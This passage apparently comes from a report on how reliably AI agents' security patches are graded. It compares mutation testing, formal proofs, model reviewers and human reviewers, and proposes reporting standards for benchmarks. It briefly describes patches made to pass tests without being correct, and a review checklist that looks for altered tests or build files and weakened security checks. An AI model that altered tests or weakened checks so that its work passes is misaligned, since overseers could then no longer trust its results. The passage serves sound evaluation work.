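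3. If the tests also catch 80% of the agent's wrong patches, it submitted about 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40 of them.
4. About eight therefore passed, so the false discovery rate is 8/68, or 12%.

This calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to catch as the agent's real faults. If the tests catch only half of the real faults, the agent submitted 64 wrong patches and 32 of them passed, which makes the false discovery rate 47% instead of 12%. The calculation also assumes that all 32 rejected patches were wrong, but strict tests can reject correct patches.

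*Mutation testing* plants bugs automatically by making many small changes to a correct program, then counts how many the tests catch. *Probe to Generate* (2026) shows that the result depends greatly on how the changes are made. Simple mechanical edits, such as swapping one comparison for another, produced a variant that passed the existing tests in 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. With the same tests, a language model produced a passing variant in 380 tasks.

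Faults created to pass the tests can't be used to estimate the tests' detection rate. Yu and colleagues, for example, told a model to keep revising each wrong patch until it passed all the tests. This is a good way to find gaps in the tests, but every finished patch goes undetected by design.

Planted faults can also reveal tests that are too strict. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) runs altered patches through both a generated test and the developers' test. The generated test is probably too lenient if it accepts a patch that the developers' test rejects, and probably too strict if it rejects a patch that the developers' test accepts. At the median, generated tests accepted about 20% of the altered patches when the developers' tests rejected them.

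*SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects both correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks and measures how well a test suite separates them. This is more informative than using the reference patch as the only example of a good fix. Its tasks may be easier to grade than most, because a model first removed tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation.

### What mutation testing, proofs and reviewers add

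| Check | What it adds | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Shows which deliberate mistakes the tests accept | Many test runs, and work to write the missing tests | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Formal verification | Covers every input within its assumptions | Writing a precise specification and a proof | Any behaviour the specification omits |
| Review by a model | Considers code that no test runs | Model fees, and people to check its verdicts | Mistakes that look convincing |
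| Review by a person | Can judge the developers' intent and the root cause | Expert time | Subtle errors, and behaviour nobody specified |

**Formal verification** proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. For the record program from earlier, one property could be that `copy_record` never writes past its 256-byte buffer. A patch that rejects only 300-byte records would fail, because a 280-byte record would still overflow the buffer. But a patch that deletes the feature would pass, since a function that does nothing never overflows a buffer. The patch that wrongly rejects a record of exactly 256 bytes would also pass.

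A second property, that the program saves every record of up to 256 bytes unchanged, would rule out both. Someone has to think of that property, even if software writes the proof. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in Le and colleagues' survey grades patches by formal proof, so there is no error rate to compare with the others.

**Model reviewers** are cheap enough to run on every patch, but they accept many bad ones. For a typical agent in Li's study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The reviewers also rejected 10% to 22% of the patches that had passed. When Li showed them the same patches again, they gave the same verdict only about 90% of the time.

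Some of those apparent errors may come from faulty tests. Another model, which could see the reference fix and the tests, reviewed 175 of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and its verdict differed from the test result in 41 cases. Adjusting for such differences lowers the judges' average false acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points, although this model could also be wrong.

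Model reviewers have also done better. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on Linux kernel patches with existing human judgements for 79 bugs, and the verdicts agreed with those judgements about 90% of the time. The tasks and definitions of a good patch differ from Li's, so this doesn't show that the kernel judge is a better model.

Disagreement between model reviewers can show where human review is most needed. In SecProbe, an expert reviewed the 41 patches whose model ratings differed widely and judged 29 of them incomplete.

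**Human reviewers** can work out why a program crashed and whether a patch fixes the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls their judgement usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities that now need patches. In the AIxCC review, checking one agent's passing patches took about a week of one person's time.

Human reviewers also make mistakes and may apply different standards. When maintainers in METR's study reviewed human patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Reading a patch more carefully can't settle whether it is correct if nobody has specified how the code should behave.

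### Grading without a reference patch

Unlike a benchmark, a team repairing a new bug has no reference patch, so it can't run the developers' tests for the fix or compare the patched program with a correct version. It can still rerun the PoC, run the regression tests, fuzz the patched program, compare it with the vulnerable version, and ask people or models to review the patch.

*P2Patch* (2026) combines several of these. It first obtains a working attack and has a model write a patch that blocks it. It then attacks the patched program, looking for other ways to exploit the same flaw. Each successful attack becomes a permanent test that later versions of the patch must pass. The final patch must also pass regression checks that compare program behaviour.

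Two people then independently check the patch against a fixed list of problems: unintended changes in behaviour, weakened security checks, altered tests or build files, and new risks. The reviewers can't see the separate attacks that the researchers keep for the final evaluation, so those attacks remain a fair test of the whole process.

Researchers can use a benchmark to measure how well such a process would work in practice. They can apply only the checks that a team would have for a new bug, then use the reference patch and the developers' tests to count how many accepted patches are wrong. This gives the *d* a team would want to know before relying on the process. Li's results suggest measuring *d* again whenever the agent changes.

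### What a benchmark should report

Le and colleagues propose that every report on a vulnerability repair benchmark include:

1. the exact prompts, with any instructions specific to a task;
2. the tools the agent had, including its access to the internet;
3. where the source code came from, and what the researchers removed to hide the fix;
4. which checks decided a pass, such as a PoC, regression tests or developers' tests;
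5. an analysis of the failures by type.

The last item should separate failed builds, broken regression tests, failures on the developers' tests, timeouts and harness faults. If the agent's own test collides with the developers' test, for example, the report should count this as a grading error, not a bad patch. RoboBugBench leaves such errors out of its success rate but reports their number, so readers can tell if they are common enough to matter.

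Le and colleagues also recommend reporting results with and without extra help, such as the PoC or build instructions. Benchmarks based on past bugs should give the score on the developers' tests next to the PoC score.

The five items cover how a benchmark produced its score, but not the error rate of its checks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* calls for reporting how many good patches a check keeps, how many faults it finds, its cost, and whether the same model wrote both the patch and the test.

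A leaderboard entry could report all this in one line. For the agent with 40 wrong patches in a sample of 200, it might read: "90% stopped the PoC; an estimated 72.5% were correct (67% to 77%), based on expert review of 200 passing patches."
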